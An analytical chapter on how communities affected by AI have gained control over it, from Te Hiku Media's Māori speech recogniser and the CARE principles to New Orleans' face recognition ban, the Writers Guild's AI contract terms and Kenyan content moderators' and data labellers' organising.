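Like Philadelphia's residents, some groups affected by AI have their own organisations and have gained some control without waiting for a company or a city to consult them. A Māori broadcaster built and owns a speech recogniser. Campaigners in New Orleans got the city to ban police use of face recognition. Hollywood writers and Kenyan data workers have challenged the companies that profit from their work. Each case raises the questions of what the group can now do, what resource or right makes this possible, who could take it away, and whether it has lasted to late 2026.

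### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), it dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language, and the charity wanted software to transcribe these recordings.

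Speech recognition software learns from recordings that people have matched with text, and very few such recordings existed in Māori. Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of them in ten days, as Mahelona and Jones (2020) recount in *Indigenous ASR*, and trained its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, a free program from Mozilla. It later used a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's own account, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), puts the software's accuracy in Māori at 92%. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) gives the same figure, and 82% for bilingual speech. If these percentages count words, as is usual, the software gets about 8 words in 100 wrong in Māori and 18 in 100 when speakers use both languages.

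Te Hiku can now transcribe its archive much faster, and it can decide who else uses the software. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* explains that people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, and that a "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship) licence bars anyone from using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. If a security firm wanted to use the recogniser to monitor Māori phone calls, Te Hiku could refuse, and the firm would breach the licence if it went ahead.

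This control comes mainly from owning the archive and from the trust of the people who added to it. Public money mattered too. The government's Ka Hao Fund paid for the first project, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A ministry is also funding a seven-year programme called Papa Reo, which should let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. A future government could decline to renew that funding, but it couldn't take back the recordings.

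Te Hiku has firm control over its own model but hardly any over what other people do with the language, because the licence is weaker against companies that don't need Te Hiku's data. For example, Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and trained on audio from the internet, also transcribes Māori.

The recogniser and its licence were still in place in 2026, and other Māori projects have adopted the idea of guardianship. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan helped make a synthetic Māori voice based on a speaker named Katipa. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* reports that Keegan is discussing with Katipa's three iwi how they could become the voice's guardians, instead of releasing it to the public. The project is less secure than Te Hiku's because it runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year.

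### The CARE principles

Te Hiku's approach is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the best-known statement of this idea, the CARE principles. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, took part in developing them, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*.

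Supporters of open data already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Embedding Project's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* says that these principles concentrate on making data easier to share and ignore history and differences in power. CARE adds four requirements, which University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* sets out:

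- Collective benefit: people must design data systems so that Indigenous peoples can benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in the data and respect their authority to control it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must be open about how their use of it helps Indigenous peoples to govern themselves and benefits them as a group.
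- Ethics: from the moment anyone collects the data, what happens to Indigenous peoples and their rights should matter more than any other consideration.

Suppose a university owns recordings of Māori elders from the 1950s. A librarian who followed only FAIR would label them well and put them online. Under CARE, she would first ask the elders' iwi whether they wanted this. The iwi might say no, or agree to publish the songs but not the family histories.

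CARE is soft law, so a university could praise it and still put everything online. But its second principle, unlike most of what AI ethics guidelines contain, is about who should decide. The welfare claimants in the imagined city could have used a similar principle, since they complained that they had no part in deciding whether the city should score them. Te Hiku is better placed than the elders' iwi, because it has the recordings and doesn't need a university to follow CARE.

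The CARE principles also leave open who within a group controls its data. Shedlock, whom The Spinoff interviewed, said that owning data as an individual is "a very Pākehā" idea, meaning one from New Zealanders of European descent. Shedlock regards information about a family or an iwi as collective. Yet Te Hiku's contributors each retain ownership of what they gave. If a woman wanted to withdraw her grandmother's recording and the rest of the iwi wanted to keep it, the principles wouldn't settle which of them had the authority to decide.

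### A ban in New Orleans

In December 2020, the New Orleans city council banned the police from using face recognition, after a campaign by Eye on Surveillance, a coalition of local groups. The police had denied for years that they used the technology. Only weeks before the vote, they admitted that state and federal agencies had been running searches for them.

The ban protected residents in a way that correcting the software's error rates could not, because it barred police from using even a perfectly accurate system. But a majority of the council could reverse it. In July 2022, after the ban had lasted 19 months and with murders rising, the council let police use face recognition to investigate violent crimes.

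The campaign still influenced the 2022 rules, which allowed officers to use a match only as a lead and required the police to report their searches to the council. In 2023, Politico used those reports to show that nearly all the searches in the first year were for Black suspects and that most searches failed to identify anyone. Residents could not have known this without the reporting rule.

The 2022 rules allowed officers to search only for a particular suspect, but in May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been scanning the faces of passers-by with its own cameras for about two years and sending automatic alerts to police officers. The police chief had decided to pause the alerts a month earlier, but residents had no control over that decision or over the scanning.

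Refusing a technology can also mean losing something useful. The Post reported that the live alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, and some of the people arrested might otherwise have hurt somebody. A supporter of the ban can reply that residents are entitled to weigh that benefit against being watched, which is a good answer as long as the people most at risk from crime had a say. The council that lifted the ban was as properly elected as the one that passed it, so the campaigners can more fairly complain about the scanning, which nobody had voted for.

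### What the Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Screen Daily (2023) reports that the guild valued the resulting contract at $233 million a year, compared with the $86 million the studios had offered and the $429 million it had first demanded. Of the 8,525 members who cast a valid vote, 8,435 approved the contract.

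The studios at first refused to discuss AI, but the final contract included several terms on it, which the Writers Guild of America lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Nothing that AI produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work.

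The last of these affects pay. Rewriting somebody else's script pays less than writing a new one, so without the contract, a studio could generate a screenplay with a chatbot and offer a writer the lower fee to fix it. Under the contract, she is the first writer of the screenplay, and the studio has to pay and credit her accordingly. The studio may still use the chatbot, but it saves much less.

The writers got this through "power with". The studios would have replaced a single writer who refused to work, but they couldn't replace nearly all of them at once. American labour law also protects the right to bargain collectively. A contract binds the studios until it expires, unlike Google's pledge to its protesting employees, which Google could edit.

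The contract expired in May 2026, and its successor runs until May 2030. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says that the new contract keeps every AI protection from 2023. A new term, set out in full in the guild's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it sells an AI company a licence to train on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

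This term is much weaker than those of 2023. Writers have a right to be told about the sale and to discuss it, which is close to consultation, but the studio may pay them nothing. The term also applies only when the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the studio gets paid, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. Under this term, a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts doesn't have to tell the guild. The guild couldn't easily have claimed more by right, because the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts.

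The guild had also bargained from a weaker position, without a strike and while the industry was shrinking. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). That is a large majority, but only a little over half as many members voted as in 2023.

It's hard to tell how much difference the AI terms have made. The guild's magazine, Written By, reported that after meeting every major studio, the guild had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material. The terms may have made this unprofitable. Or the studios may have found the scripts poor, or failed to disclose their use of AI, which the guild relies heavily on them to do. The terms also don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers, and the rules on rewrite fees don't help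 writers who aren't hired.

### Kenya's content moderators

The writers had a long-established union, wealthy employers and work that was hard to replace quickly. Content moderators in Nairobi had no such union, and their work was easier to replace. They checked Facebook posts for a wealthy company, Meta, but did so through an outsourcing firm, Sama. Some told the Associated Press that they were paid 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month to watch horrific material for eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

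Sama laid off scores of moderators in early 2023. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, they sued Sama and Meta for unfair dismissal, and more than 150 moderators formed a union that year. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them. In June 2023 a Kenyan judge ruled that Facebook was their "true employer". Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the moderators' case, says in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that this was probably the first such ruling in the world.

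Progress since then has been slow. DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (2023) reports that the moderators rejected a settlement that October because they thought the offer was too low, and that in December a judge found Meta was not in contempt of court for leaving dozens of them unpaid. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that they could sue Meta in Kenya. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court ordered a Meta director and several people on Sama's side to face cross-examination about their written statements. By then the case covered 187 moderators, who also allege forced labour, human trafficking and harm to their mental health.

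No court had decided those allegations when Ngugi (2026) described the dispute that November in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. After more than three years, the moderators can make a Meta director answer questions under oath, which most people affected by AI cannot do. But they have not won compensation, and Meta can afford to wait much longer than they can.

Some of their colleagues used EU data protection law to find out what they had signed. For the study *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), five former moderators from Kenya and Nigeria asked their old employers for all the personal data they held on them. Two had worked for Sama and three for Teleperformance, which is based in Paris. The law entitles people to copies of their data, and it can cover workers in Africa if their employer moves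 their data into or out of Europe. Five of the seven researchers on the paper belonged to the moderators' union.

Getting the documents took from November 2024 to March 2025 and as many as three follow-up requests, and one reply from Teleperformance contained a broken link. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or letter of appointment. One worker, whose contract gave the job as "Swahili customer service representative", was told at the interview that the work would be translation but in fact moderated content. Salaries at Teleperformance were 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. One contract came up for renewal for a single week. Two workers also obtained the secrecy agreements they had signed at Sama, which covered information about employees and lasted for five years after the workers left. Anyone who obeyed such an agreement strictly could hardly discuss working hours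 with colleagues, let alone recruit them to a union.

The workers can now prove what their employers agreed to and what they left out, and they have written tutorials and a template so that others can make the same request. The right to make this request depends on European legislators, whom Kenyan workers can't vote for, and it gives them information but not higher pay. Tighanimine and colleagues describe how voluntary improvements can slip back. Sama met none of the standards when Fairwork, a project that scores employers, first assessed it. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but at the next assessment it scored 3.

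### The data labellers' association

Kenyans who label training data for AI systems have also organised. Ten of them formed a group in late 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to set one up in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association (WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. It wants better pay and mental health care, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements.

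The association and WageIndicator, a non-profit that collects data on pay, surveyed labellers during a wave of redundancies. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on the 57 who replied. In the previous month, men had earned an average of 26,107 shillings from their main platform or employer and women 21,850, about 16% less, though these figures aren't adjusted for hours worked. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs. The survey is evidence of a problem but can't show how common it is, because the sample was small and self-selected.

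The association has made few concrete gains so far. It can speak for labellers in public, and its leaders say they met and trained about 30,000 workers in six months. WageIndicator also mentions that CloudFactory, an outsourcing company, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. Most members keep their membership secret because they fear losing work.

They have good reason to be careful. In early 2026, workers at Sama told Swedish journalists that they had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex and using the toilet. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, as The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* describes. This sequence doesn't prove that Meta was retaliating, but workers in Nairobi who are thinking of talking to a journalist now know that job losses followed when others did.

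The number of members is therefore a poor measure of a group's power, just as the number of users was a poor measure of whether a free AI agent helped claimants. How easily the company could replace the group matters more, as it does for an ethics office. The studios couldn't move their writers' jobs abroad within a few months, but Meta could drop a thousand labellers in a week.

### Small projects and large suppliers

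Te Hiku has one recogniser for one language, and four workers have obtained their contracts or letters of appointment from two companies. Neither changes much in the AI industry, but both matter because other people can copy them. Papa Reo exists to help more communities build speech tools, and the next moderator who wants her contract can start from the template. The writers' agreement is harder to copy, because few groups of workers could stop an industry for 148 days.

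Dependence on large firms is a more serious worry. Te Hiku needs NVIDIA's software, and anyone who trains such models needs chips that very few companies make. If NVIDIA withdrew its toolkit, Te Hiku would lose months of work, but it would keep its recordings, which nobody else could supply. It has already changed software once, and it was able to carry on after Mozilla stopped developing DeepSpeech. A community that only rented a finished model from a large company would have nothing to move to another supplier.

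Groups that keep their distance from large firms may also give up benefits. In July 2026 Google announced a project with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the government's Māori language commission, to make Google Maps pronounce Māori place names more accurately (Tukaki (2026), in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Everyone in New Zealand who uses the app for directions will hear the result, and Te Hiku could not reach so many people by itself. If Keegan's synthetic voice stays with three iwi, a learner elsewhere may never hear it.

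The reply is that guardianship doesn't have to mean saying no. For its 2024 collaboration on Māori language tools, the public broadcaster RNZ set terms that barred anyone from profiting from access to the recordings or reusing them beyond what had been agreed. Iwi could offer Google a licence on similar terms. If Google turned it down, Google would be partly responsible for the learner's loss. A group that owns its data can also decide to share it later, but it can't recall a model it has released publicly.

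### Who gains inside the group

A gain for a group's leaders may not reach everyone in the group. For example, the main achievement of the writers' 2026 agreement was to rescue the guild's health fund. The studios will pay in $280 million more over four years. In return, the guild accepted that from July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for cover, up from $46,759 in 2025. Writers who earn between those amounts will have to rely on credits from better years, which will be harder to collect. Until now, everyone who qualified for cover earned at least one credit a year, but from 2027 the first credit will require earnings of $200,000.

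The guild argues that a writer has to earn nearly $190,000 to generate enough contributions to cover the average cost of her own care, so the fund still subsidises most lower earners and would have been worse off without the deal. That may well be right, but the writers who work least still carry a good deal of the cost of saving the fund. The guild is also an employer, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) noted that the guild's own staff were striking or threatening to strike while it negotiated with the studios.

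Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, so Māori from other parts of the country have no formal say in how it licenses a speech recogniser for their shared language. In Kenya, leaders have taken more risk than their members. The five moderators who requested their data had already spoken publicly about their work, so they had less to lose by giving their names. The thousand labellers who stay anonymous benefit from that, but they can't easily stand for office or criticise their leaders in public.

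None of this is a reason to let studios or Meta decide alone. Guild members can vote out their officers, and 456 of them voted against the 2026 deal, whereas nobody in the data labellers' association can vote on who runs Meta. But a company or government that negotiates with a group should find out how the group's leaders got their positions and whether a member who disagrees has somewhere to complain.

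### What law and public money contributed

Te Hiku probably couldn't have built its recogniser so soon without public funds, although its archive and volunteers came before the money. The New Orleans ban was itself a law. The moderators' case would have ended in 2023 if Kenya's courts had accepted that Meta was outside their jurisdiction. The writers relied on law less visibly, in that it protects their union, and courts and arbitrators enforce the union's contracts. The data labellers' association, which has had the least help from law or public money, has won the least.

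A government can also take the company's side. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has effectively done so because it wants outsourcing jobs. That case is about a different complaint, that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray, but the government has the same interest in keeping Meta's contractors in Nairobi. After 1,108 people lost their jobs at once, many Kenyans who need work may agree with the government.

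Kenya's courts have been more helpful. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, by Omelo and Nyarianya, describes a ruling that gave outsourced workers the right to join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements. That could help moderators and labellers employed by outsourcing companies, but it does much less for people who find tasks on a platform and count as self-employed.

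Stronger rules in Kenya alone might also lead companies to move the work to another country. Partly for this reason, the data labellers and the moderators' union joined other Kenyan platform workers in calling for an international convention on decent work at the 2026 International Labour Conference in Geneva, as The Standard (2026) reported. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so Kenya's government would still have to decide whether better conditions were worth the risk of losing contracts.
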